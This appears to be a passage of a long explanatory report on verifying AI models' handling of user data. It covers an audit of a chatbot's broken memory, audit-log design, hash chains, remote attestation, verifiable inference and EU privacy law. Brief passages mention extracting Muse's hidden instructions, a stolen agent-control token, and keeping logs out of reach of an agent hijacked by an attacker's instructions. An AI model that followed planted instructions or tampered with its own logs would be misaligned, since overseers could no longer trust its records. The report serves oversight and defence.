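Ikeda and Ishikawa tried the audit on their chatbot Lita, which could start conversations as well as reply. Nine colleagues, all IT consultants, used it on Slack for about a month in spring 2026, then answered an anonymous questionnaire. The logs also cover the first author's account.

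Lita's software wrote to its three lasting memory layers 839 times:

| Memory layer | What it stored | Entries written | Entries left at the end | Did the accumulation step run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Facts about each user | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| User model | Patterns in each user's behaviour | 402 | 106 | No |
| Self-narrative | Things Lita had "noticed" about itself | 184 | 50 | No |

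In the two layers that failed, the software was meant to give each new observation a confidence score of 0.3 and compare it with the existing entries. If the observation matched an entry, the software would raise that entry's score by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. When the store was full, it would discard the entry with the lowest score. This was meant to keep recurring observations and eventually remove one-off ones.

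To compare two entries, the software split each one into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. In English, "prefers short summaries of work emails" and "likes short summaries of long emails" would match, because they share four words. Lita's notes were in Japanese, which doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and could never find a match.

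Every score therefore stayed at 0.3, so the software discarded the oldest entries first. A weekly step for condensing the self-narrative never ran either, because no other part of the program called it.

The user model lost 73.6% of its 402 observations, and it lost the largest share for the people who talked most. It kept 12 of 61 for the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 for the quietest. The broken test explains only part of the loss, because the user model had room for only 12 observations per person, or 120 across the ten accounts, and so could never have kept more than 30% of them as separate entries. A working test would still have combined repeated observations and given the software a better basis for choosing which ones to discard.

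The next table compares the logs with users' ratings. Percentages in the ratings column are average positions on the rating scale, so 50% is the midpoint.

| Claim about Lita | Users' rating | What the audit found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It remembered past conversations | 66.7% | All 253 facts survived, and the software retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| It understood my interests | 50.0% | The user model discarded most observations and never raised a score | Contradicted for the intended mechanism; unresolved for other routes |
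| Conversations with everyone changed it | One of nine agreed | The step meant to consolidate changes never ran | Contradicted for the intended mechanism; unresolved for other routes |
| It is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of participants' messages | Supported |
| It finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | Nobody audited this claim | Unresolved |

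A midpoint rating for "understood my interests" is unenthusiastic, but it gives little sign that the mechanism had failed completely. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that people notice when a chatbot recalls something but not when it discards an observation. They may then give the broken memory credit for what the working one does. The participants could also have been right that Lita partly understood them, because the surviving observations still reached the model.

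The participants seem to have been more sceptical of the claim that they had changed Lita. But five of the nine neither agreed nor disagreed, and no single user could judge the effect of conversations "with everyone". The claim also came from the study's design. Lita's model was instructed to record what it had noticed about itself, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, later condensed these notes into the statements that participants rated.

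To estimate what a repair would have done, the researchers replaced the broken test with GPT-4o and replayed the 184 self-narrative entries. The model merged 47 entries when asked whether each new one added anything, but only one when asked whether two entries recorded the same realisation. Two researchers who applied the first question to 100 pairs by hand agreed on 58, hardly more than chance. So even with complete logs, the operators couldn't tell how much harm the fault had done.

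They had also missed the fault for months. The first author checked the statements for the questionnaire against Lita's stored notes in April, four months before the audit revealed it. Participants could list what Lita remembered about them, but a list of current notes doesn't show that the software has never combined any.

The study included only nine colleagues and no comparison group, and seven of the nine typically spent less than five minutes at a time with Lita. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers couldn't match ratings to logs to check whether the people who lost the most observations felt least understood. They had also built the system they were auditing, and they decided which mechanism each claim depended on. The study shows that a memory system can fail without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens in commercial assistants.

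### What a log must contain to settle a dispute

Lita's logs were good enough to reveal a broken memory step, but a dispute about permission needs more. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that the records of an AI agent must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. In the invented case, they would require the following:

| Condition | What the log needs |
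|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which messages the software read, from which app, when, and what it did with them |
| Lifecycle coverage | The stages around each read, including permission prompts, refusals, failed attempts and retries |
| Policy checkability | Enough detail to apply a rule such as "read messages only while the Messages permission is on" |
| Responsibility attribution | Whether the user, the model, a background process or another program started the read |
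| Evidence integrity | Protection against undetected edits |

Suppose the provider's only relevant log entry is "3 November, 09:05, message sync completed, 214 items". This is good evidence that the provider received something, but it doesn't show which messages were received or what started the sync. It also doesn't show whether the user refused permission at 09:02 or whether the permission was on at 09:05.

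More entries of the same kind wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can decide from the log whether the software followed the rule. The row number that Aten found, which Tom's Hardware also reported, leaves the same gap because it doesn't show which permissions were active.

A missing entry is also ambiguous, because the software may not have read any messages or may have read them without logging it. The operator can reduce this ambiguity by logging the start and end of every check, even when the software finds nothing. An entry such as "message check finished, nothing read" is more informative than no entry, though it still depends on the software reporting correctly.

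Attribution can go wrong even when a log records every command. In September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malicious software already on the computer steal the token used to control the agent. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that he used the flaw to get the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the flaw within a day. A log that identified the user only by that token would have recorded the attacker's request as the user's.

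Detailed logging needn't slow an assistant noticeably. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool that checks and logs an agent's actions before they happen, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. They developed Aegis themselves and haven't yet demonstrated a complete audit of a working product. Aegis is also less reliable at recording the full chain of requests behind an action than at recording what carried it out.

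The method covers rules that software can check mechanically, such as requiring permission before access. It can't show whether the new summaries are better.

### How chained hashes expose edits

A provider that controls its own log might change an awkward entry after a complaint. Chained hashes make such changes easier to detect. A hash is a short code that software calculates from text. Changing even one letter produces a different code. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find another text with the same code.

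In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from its text together with the code of the entry before it. Suppose the user refused access to their messages, the app uploaded them anyway, and the log recorded both events. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Log entry | Code carried over from the previous entry | Original code | Code after changing "refused" to "allowed" and recalculating the chain |
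|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:02, user refused access to messages | None | 8d31 | 1be6 |
| 2. 09:05, app uploaded 214 messages | 8d31 | 52fa | a470 |
| 3. 09:06, software saved the note "prefers short summaries" | 52fa | c907 | 39dd |

If an employee changes only the first entry, its code becomes 1be6. The second entry still contains 8d31, so an auditor who recalculates the codes will find the mismatch.

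The employee could avoid this by recalculating the whole chain. The codes would then fit together again, but the last one would be 39dd instead of c907. An auditor can detect the change only with a trustworthy copy of the original last code. The auditor would also need that copy to detect the deletion of the last entry, since the first two still form a valid chain.

Chaining also can't show that the first entry was true when the software wrote it. A bug like the one in iOS 15, which turned on a setting for people who had declined it, could lead software to log "user allowed access", and the chain would preserve that false entry.

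A valid chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the software never recorded the upload, the log would go straight from the refusal to the saved note, and the codes would still match. An auditor might get suspicious because the note has no source. If the software had also failed to log the note, the auditor would have no reason to suspect a gap.

### Receipts held by outside parties

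The provider can make its log harder to rewrite by regularly sending the latest code to someone it doesn't control. If it emailed c907 to the user on 3 November, it couldn't later present a chain ending in 39dd as the original without contradicting that email. If it also signed the email digitally, others could confirm who sent it, and the provider couldn't easily accuse the user of making it up. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as stronger evidence than hash chains alone.

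The receipt has to exist before the dispute. A code issued a week after the complaint protects the log only against later changes, and the provider could already have altered earlier entries. The user can't reconstruct the log from the code, so the provider still has to produce the entries. If it refuses, the receipt shows only that it once had a log with that code.

Another company's independent records can reveal events the provider left out. If an assistant reads a connected mailbox, the email company may record the access. Columbus suggests that security teams check the connected service's audit trail, along with records of connector activity and newly issued API keys (codes that let one program use another). Checking only the connections approved through an ordinary sign-in screen can miss those made with a key the user supplied.

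In the invented case, the user believes they never connected their mailbox. An email company's record that the assistant opened it would contradict that. Finding no such record would make it less likely that the assistant read the mailbox, but an app could still have read texts from a Mac or a notification. Those reads happen on the user's device, so the other companies involved may have no record of them.

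### Logs that assistants show their users

Muse users don't have to rely only on what the agent tells them in a chat. When Meta launched Muse, it promised "a complete audit trail of everything [the agent] has done and plans to do" (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). By November, it had also promised a record of every permission the user has approved (Meta, *Muse Now Available in the UK*, 2026).

Someone in Aten's position could use such a record to compare the date they approved access to messages with the date Muse first used them. However, the announcement mentions approvals but not refusals, and it doesn't say whether the record includes permissions granted through macOS or Android, how long Meta keeps it, or what protects it from edits.

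Businesses, at least, may find it difficult to get the record out of Muse. Columbus found no way for a company's security team to export Muse's audit trail to its own monitoring software or view employees' use in one place. He wrote in September, so Meta may have added these features since.

Which part of the system writes the log also matters. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) says that the agent works inside an isolated part of its virtual machine, while services such as Sentinel run outside it. If those services write the log and store it outside the isolated part, an agent that malfunctions or follows an attacker's instructions should be unable to change it. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) points out that "the audit trail is one Meta writes", so the log would be better evidence than the agent's own explanation, but Meta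 could still control it.

Even an accurate and complete record of what Muse did wouldn't cover what Meta did with the data afterwards. Meta says it doesn't use interactions containing private messages, such as emails, to improve its models. Training happens in other systems, so a user would need records from those systems to check that claim.

ChatGPT offers more limited records, such as the sources beneath some replies and, on some accounts, earlier versions of saved memories. These can help trace a particular summary, but they aren't a log of every action or permission.

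A provider can have a technical reason for not offering raw logs immediately. Meta's *Data logs* (2025) describes how the company added detailed records, such as content a person has viewed on Facebook, to its downloadable files in 2024. The database groups these records by date and time instead of by person, so finding one person's records means searching those of more than three billion users. Meta says making this practical took years. This reason is weaker for Muse, because each user has a separate virtual machine that Sheasha calls the "system of record" for everything they put into the product.

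Anyone investigating Muse should save screenshots of the record before resetting Muse. Meta says a reset deletes all the user's Muse data, which may include the evidence.

### The privacy cost of fuller logs

A log that contains every message an assistant has read is a second copy of the user's private messages, and it may remain after the user deletes the originals. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in laws such as the GDPR that companies should collect no more personal data than they need.

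One compromise is to log a hash of each message instead of its text. A user who still has the original can calculate its hash and check whether it matches the log. The provider can then delete its copy of the message without breaking the chain.

An ordinary hash gives short or predictable messages little protection. Someone with the log could hash all 10,000 four-digit codes within moments and find the one in a text. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before hashing it. The user needs that number to check the match later, so the provider has to share it with them and keep any other copy separate from the log.

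Hashes also hide information an auditor might need. An auditor can use them to confirm that the assistant read a particular email, but not to judge whether "prefers short summaries" was a reasonable conclusion from it. Nian and colleagues mention hashed summaries, redaction and selective recording as possible remedies, but haven't established which preserve enough detail for an audit.

Fuller logs can also expose other people. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* cites a WIRED report that security researcher Karan Joshi extracted some of Muse's internal instructions. The instructions describe an hourly process that can create "a page for every person in the user's life", with details such as where someone lives and their relationship to the user. Meta says it doesn't link information about non-users from outside sources to any Meta account, or store it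 in a way that lets the company reasonably identify who it's about.

The instructions are evidence of what Muse can do, but they don't prove that it has created a page about a particular friend. Lita's code also described steps that never ran. Logging every change to these pages would help show whether Muse created one, but if the log included the text, it would keep another copy of details about people who never agreed to have them stored.

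To settle a dispute about permission, the provider rarely needs to log the full text of messages. It is usually enough to record the time, the app, the number of messages, the permission in force and a protected hash of each message. If the dispute is about what the assistant learned from an email, the user can choose to show that email to the auditor.

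## Proving what software the provider's servers run

Even if an outsider holds a receipt that can stop a provider from rewriting its log, the software may not have logged everything it did. Remote attestation addresses this by identifying the software a server is running, in a statement signed by the server's hardware. A phone can require this statement before it sends anything.

Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, distinguishes a promise about how a service will handle data from a technical limit on what the service can do. A privacy setting is a promise, and attestation can turn part of that promise into a technical limit.

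### How a phone checks a server

Suppose the assistant in the invented case used attestation for its email summaries. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The provider finishes a version of its server software and adds the software's measurement to a public list. The measurement is a hash of the software.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software before running it.
3. A security chip signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves the chip. It also signs a public encryption key belonging to that server.
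4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public list.
5. If the measurement is there, the phone encrypts the email with the server's key and sends it. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

The encryption key in step 3 stops a dishonest provider from showing the phone a valid statement from one server and then letting a different server read the email.

Suppose an employee adds a line of code that copies emails into a training set, which changes the measurement from 6e20 to b93f. Because b93f isn't on the list, the phone doesn't send the email. The employee could add b93f to the list, but anyone could then see that the provider had approved another version and ask to inspect it.

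This kind of public, append-only list is called a transparency log. It can't stop a provider from approving bad software, but it makes that software hard to run secretly or on only one person's data.

A phone can check that the log includes an entry without downloading the whole log. In a common design, software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single code represents the whole log. A log with a million entries has about 20 levels, so the phone needs only about 20 codes for the check. Outsiders still have to compare the final codes they receive, because a dishonest provider could show users one log and researchers another.

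### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's phone or computer. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of the same kind, treats Apple's system as the state of the art.

The design described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* backs each main promise with a technical restriction:

| Promise | How the design enforces it |
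|---|---|
| Servers keep nothing after they reply | The software deletes the request's data. Each server also creates new disk encryption keys whenever its security chip restarts, so it can no longer read anything left on the disk |
| Apple's staff can't look inside | The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only log entries and metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave |
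| Nobody can single out one user | Another company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a subset of the servers |
| Outsiders can verify the software | The phone sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in the transparency log |

Apple calls the first of these stateless processing. The third protects against a provider that runs the software it claims to run for most people but a special version for one account.

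Apple says it publishes the software image of every production release within 90 days of adding the release to its log, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. A phone can therefore send data to software that nobody outside Apple has inspected yet. Researchers might not find a hidden copying routine until it had run for weeks.

The images contain machine code, which is much harder to read than the source code programmers write. Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs nearly the same server software on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can use it to download releases, check that the log is consistent and send test requests. Apple pays up to $1,000,000 for reports of the most serious flaws.

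Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used this environment to find a flaw in how servers start up, and that Apple paid him $150,000. According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026), the flaw could expose details such as the timing and length of requests, but not their full text. Apple has fixed it, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it against real users.

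The discovery supports letting outsiders inspect the software. It also exposed a gap in attestation, since approved software can behave differently if an attacker changes the settings it reads.

Apple also commissioned an audit of how it prepares servers for the system. Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) found its controls on that process effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The auditors gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. They restricted the report to Apple, members of its security research programme and its business customers, so an ordinary iPhone owner isn't supposed to rely on it.

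"Stateless" has become a less exact description of the system as it has grown. Apple's 2024 description said that the servers kept no user data once they had returned a response. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, has a copy of the contents list from Apple's updated security guide. One entry describes an agent that handles conversations over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state", meaning it can carry some information from one request to the next. This is necessary for a conversation, and the servers may still delete everything when it ends.

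### The part that runs on Google's servers

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would also use Google Cloud (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). Apple had reportedly tried a modified version of Google's Gemini model on its own servers and found it too slow (MacRumors, *Apple's Overhauled Siri Will Reportedly Run on Nvidia's Blackwell Chips*, 2026). The model that now runs on Google Cloud, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and multi-step tasks.

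These servers combine Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two extra protections for machines that belong to another company. Apple keeps an append-only record of every Google Cloud machine in the system, to make it harder for someone to add a tampered one. For components that could leak user data, it bases attestation on security hardware from at least two independent makers, so compromising one maker shouldn't be enough to defeat the check.

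Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple have built an open-source version of the software that manages the machines, so that outsiders can inspect it.

Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer. In July it added a prompt asking for permission before some features send data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). By November, the new Siri was in beta and Apple's most capable cloud model was running on Google's servers, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026).

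There is less independent evidence for the part of the system that runs on Google's servers. Apple has promised to publish its software images, provide research tools and update the security guide. ConductAtlas's copy of the guide's contents list has no separate chapter on Google Cloud, although other chapters may cover it. Ernst & Young's audit covered servers with Apple chips, and the audit period ended before the June announcement. HotHardware's *Apple Taps NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs In Google Cloud To Power Next-Gen Siri* says that no one, including Google and Apple, can look at the data. Apple designed the system to achieve this, but no published review has confirmed it for the Google servers.

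An iPhone owner can at least check what the phone sent. The Apple Intelligence Report, under Privacy & Security in the settings, records requests that went to Private Cloud Compute.

### Google, WhatsApp and Muse

Other providers have built or promised similar systems, but outsiders can inspect less of them:

| System | In service? | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple chips | Yes, since 2024 | Software images, the transparency log and some source code |
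| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Yes, in beta | Apple has promised the same access |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Yes, since November 2025 | A technical description |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Yes, since 2025 | A technical paper and a log of software measurements |
| Muse Confidential VM | Not at Muse's launch in September 2026 | Meta's outline of the plan |

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, a system it introduced for features on its Pixel phones. The reviewers found a timing weakness that might, in some conditions, help someone link a request to a user. They also concluded that the design strictly limited the exposure of user data unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise, which is a large exception for a user who distrusts the company. *OpenPcc* argues that Google's assurances are hard to verify because the system is closed-source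 and Google provides no software image to inspect. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the reviewers' work.

Meta first used Private Processing to summarise unread WhatsApp messages. As in Apple's system, the phone checks the server's software before sending it anything. Meta has also commissioned outside security reviews of Private Processing. Axios reports that Meta has begun rolling out Incognito Chat, a mode for temporary conversations with Meta AI that uses a design similar to Apple's. These protections cover only the features that use them, so someone who switches from Incognito Chat to an ordinary Meta AI conversation is again covered by Meta's general privacy policy.

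Muse currently gives each user a virtual machine called a Secure VM. Meta's policies bar it from looking inside, but Meta executive David Singleton told *Wired* that it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Meta has promised a Confidential VM that would run on protected hardware, with users holding the keys. Gear Live argues that this would make a difference to people wary of Meta, because they would no longer have to rely on the company to police itself.

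Agents have to send data elsewhere to do their work, and encrypting the virtual machine would not protect that data once it leaves. Meta suspended Muse's link-sharing feature after researchers found that shared links could expose sensitive information, as Observer reported. According to a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), there is no standard way to prove with hardware which code an agent is running, and MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools, doesn't tie a tool to an attested server. An agent in a Confidential VM could therefore send an email's contents to a tool whose software nobody has verified.

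### What attestation adds to the five claims

Records can disprove the claim that the provider used the data for nothing else, but they can't prove it. If researchers have inspected the server software and found no way for it to save a message or send it elsewhere, and the phone has confirmed through attestation that the server runs that software, users have good reason to believe that the data wasn't used for anything else on that server.

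| Claim in the invented case | What attestation could show |
|---|---|
| The provider collected the messages with permission | Nothing about permission |
| Something changed | Whether the server software changed, and when the provider logged the new version |
| The messages caused the change | Whether the software had any way to learn from earlier messages |
| The summaries got better | Nothing |
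| The provider used the messages for nothing else | Whether the software could save them or pass them on |

The third row is hard to reconcile with the assistant's sentence, because a server that forgets every message after replying can't learn from those messages later. If the provider claims both stateless processing and summaries that improve by "learning from your messages", the learning must happen somewhere else, such as in notes stored on the phone. Axios similarly notes that Apple's approach can limit how much of a user's history the company keeps for personalisation.

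Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's design, explains that the promise to delete requests after answering them can't cover training, because a model retains something from the requests it is trained on. Apple's separate opt-in for training on Siri requests must therefore rely on data that reaches Apple outside the stateless system.

Attestation cannot show that the summaries are more useful. An approved release could start leaving out deadlines, and every measurement and signature would still be valid.

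### Proving which model wrote the answer

Verifiable inference lets a provider prove that an output came from the model it claims to have used. One method includes the model's weights in the attested measurement. Others don't require trusted hardware on the provider's servers.

To use cryptographic proofs, the provider first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the provider to one exact model without revealing the model. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produces that answer from the given input. A user's device can check the proof without a copy of the model.

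This is feasible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes 4,000³, or 64 billion, multiplications.

The checker can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether:

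A × (B × r) = C × r

Each side now involves multiplying a matrix by a single column, so the test needs only about 48 million multiplications. A wrong C passes the test at most half the time. If the test is repeated 20 times with fresh random columns, a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every time, and the 20 tests together take about a 67th of the original work.

This shortcut, known as Freivalds' algorithm, requires the checker to have the matrices, which most providers keep secret. Cryptographic proofs let the provider keep them secret, but the more elaborate mathematics makes these proofs slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to generate a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Even if newer methods were ten times faster, proving each answer from a model of that size would take over a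 minute, and the largest open models have around a trillion parameters.

Statistical checks require much less computation. The provider saves a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations with each answer. An auditor with a copy of the model later runs the same text through it and compares the results with the fingerprint. The auditor can process the whole answer at once, which is faster than generating it word by word. *TOPLOC* (2025), one such method, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or less than 2 kilobytes for a 200-token summary. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and a very small alteration to the model might go undetected.

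An auditor can check a random sample instead of every answer. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The provider must save the fingerprints before it learns which answers the auditor will choose.

| Method | Extra work for the provider | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that includes the model | Little per answer | Trust in the hardware, and the model's published measurement |
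| Cryptographic proof | Minutes per answer, even for a fairly small model | The proof and the published commitment |
| Statistical fingerprint | Little per answer | A copy of the model |

Outsiders can run statistical tests of model identity on ordinary outputs with less cooperation from the provider, but these tests can't link a particular answer to a specific model in this way.

Verifiable inference would help check the claim about what caused the improvement. If proofs showed that the same model wrote the summaries before and after the apparent improvement, new training couldn't explain the difference. The cause would have to be something else, such as a stored note, a new instruction or a retrieved email. But a proof that a model processed an input doesn't show how the provider got that input. The proof would still be valid if the input contained a text message the user had never agreed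 to share.

### Whom the user still has to trust

With attestation, a user relies on the hardware that signs the measurements rather than on the provider's policies. Anyone who obtained the signing keys could certify software that a server wasn't running. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and publishes the log for its own servers, so attestation is less useful to someone who distrusts Apple altogether. Several companies are involved on Google Cloud, which makes it harder for one of them to cheat alone, but more companies have to build their parts correctly.

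Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, university researchers showed that someone with access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including attestation keys. Chip makers generally treat such attacks as outside the scope of these protections, so the defence also depends on the security of the building and the honesty of the people who work there.

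Apple tries to make physical attacks on its servers harder and less useful. It takes high-resolution images of the servers' components during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch, and checks the machines again when they arrive at a data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Each phone encrypts its request so that only some of the servers can decrypt it, so an attacker who broke into one server could read only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose.

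Few people have the skill and time to inspect the software. In a professional review described in zkSecurity's *phala dstack*, two consultants spent less than three weeks in 2025 examining open-source software for running programs in protected virtual machines. The review excluded a library that handles the software's certificates and covered only one version, while providers keep releasing new ones. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, systems that need high assurance may still require source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that published source code produces the software in use.

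Even a perfect server can't control what an app does before contacting it. The app in the invented case could encrypt an email for an attested server and send a second copy to an ordinary one. It could also upload the user's notifications to an analytics company unrelated to the summaries. Apple's protections also stop applying when a user chooses to let Siri pass a request to ChatGPT. Traffic checks may reveal the second copy leaving the phone, but they can't show what happens to it on a server without attestation.

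## What regulators and independent auditors can check

A user can't see what happens to a copy of their email on a provider's ordinary servers, but a regulator can demand the records and fine the provider if they show a breach. An independent auditor can inspect the servers if the provider agrees or a law requires it.

A regulator may not even need to find out whether the summaries got better, because a real improvement doesn't make covert collection lawful.

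### Why an improvement doesn't excuse covert collection

In the EU, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, and having improved the product isn't one of them. The GDPR also limits the company to the purposes it specified when it collected the data and to compatible ones. Under this rule, called purpose limitation, permission to read notifications for calendar alerts doesn't automatically cover training a model on those notifications.

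Three of the six grounds could matter in the invented case:

| Legal ground | What it requires | How it applies to the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A free, specific, informed and unambiguous choice | The user doesn't remember agreeing to share a mailbox or texts |
| Contract | The company can't provide the main service without the data | This covers summarising an email the user pasted, but probably not reading their texts |
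| Legitimate interest | The company has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the user's rights don't outweigh it | This is the provider's most likely argument |

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered all three in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had objected to Meta linking people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. One possible justification the Court considered was "product improvement".

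The judges accepted that a company can have a legitimate interest in making its product more efficient and so more attractive. But they found it "doubtful" that this interest could outweigh users' rights in Meta's case, because the processing was extensive, greatly affected users, and went beyond what users could reasonably expect. The judges left the final assessment to the German court, as the law firm Fieldfisher points out.

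A provider could argue that these doubts don't apply to summarising email, which is a much smaller operation than following most of what someone does online. Even if that is right, a company that relies on legitimate interest must tell people what that interest is when it collects data from them. A provider that hid the collection has not met that condition, even if the data improved its summaries.

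A provider that relies on consent must prove that the consent was valid, according to the ruling reproduced by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023). A user who never knowingly agreed therefore doesn't have to prove that they refused.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the legitimate-interest test to AI models. Under the opinion, developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but regulators judge each case on its facts. One important fact is what users could reasonably expect, given the service, its privacy settings and what the company told them.

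A provider can strengthen its position by offering everyone an unconditional opt-out before it uses their data. It can also wait between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to object. Neither measure helps someone who doesn't know about the collection.

### The providers' case for using real conversations

Providers have good reasons to want real data. Emails that employees invent for testing won't include every way people bury a deadline. If a provider trains only on data from volunteers, the assistant may work best for people like those volunteers. Each person who contributes a little data can also benefit from what the model learns from everyone else's data.

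Companies also argue that they already give people enough control. In 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court over the social network X's use of public posts to train its AI model, Grok. X said it had told users about the practice and given them a simple way to opt out, according to PYMNTS's *X Stops Using Some EU User Posts for AI Training*. X called the order the DPC wanted "unwarranted, overbroad" and said the order might affect its work to keep the platform safe.

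The dates weaken X's argument about control. A judge found that X began using the posts on 7 May but only started rolling out the opt-out on 16 July, so the opt-out was unavailable for the first ten weeks.

The providers' arguments support asking people for data, perhaps in a way that most will accept, but not hiding the collection. A provider that believes its interest outweighs its users' rights can publish its reasoning, which the EDPB encourages regulators to take into account.

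### The EU's proposed changes

The EU may soon strengthen providers' legal position. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would add a GDPR article on using personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest.

European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* describes how the article changed in the Council, which represents the member states. In May 2026, the Council's presidency moved the article to a recital, an explanatory note at the start of a law. In September, it returned to the main text as Article 88 bis. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

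Accounts conflict on what the article would do. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* reports that developing or running an AI system would not count as a legitimate interest by itself, and that a company would still have to explain why it needs the data and weigh the effects on people. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb reads the text as presuming that AI companies' interests override those of users. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

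The wording seems closer to TecnoAndroid's account, because the existing three-part test would remain. But European Law Blog makes a milder version of noyb's objection, arguing that companies and regulators may examine the rest of the test less carefully if lawmakers signal in advance that developing AI is a legitimate aim. The proposed article would also cover the "operation" of AI, which includes users' prompts and any information about other people in them. In the invented case, that could include a friend's texts.

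The Commission originally proposed an unconditional right to object. The Council's version relies on the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which a company can sometimes override.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. noyb's *Ranking* is based on more than 1,000 amendments that members have proposed to the privacy parts of the package.

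The package could also make evidence harder to get. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a proposal that could let companies resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. In 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose data to drivers who had used their access rights to find out how the companies' systems treated them. Under the proposal, someone trying to prove that "improved" was false advertising might find it harder to get an answer than someone asking whether a provider misused their messages, which is an obvious data protection purpose.

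### The Alexa case

In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice brought a case against Amazon that tested service improvement as a defence for keeping user data. They alleged that Amazon had repeatedly assured users of its Alexa voice assistant that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, but had kept some of this data for years and used it to help improve Alexa.

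Amazon also kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. The complaint said that even when a parent asked, Amazon failed to delete the written transcripts from all its databases. Amazon discovered that it was also failing to delete location data, but repeatedly failed to fix the problem.

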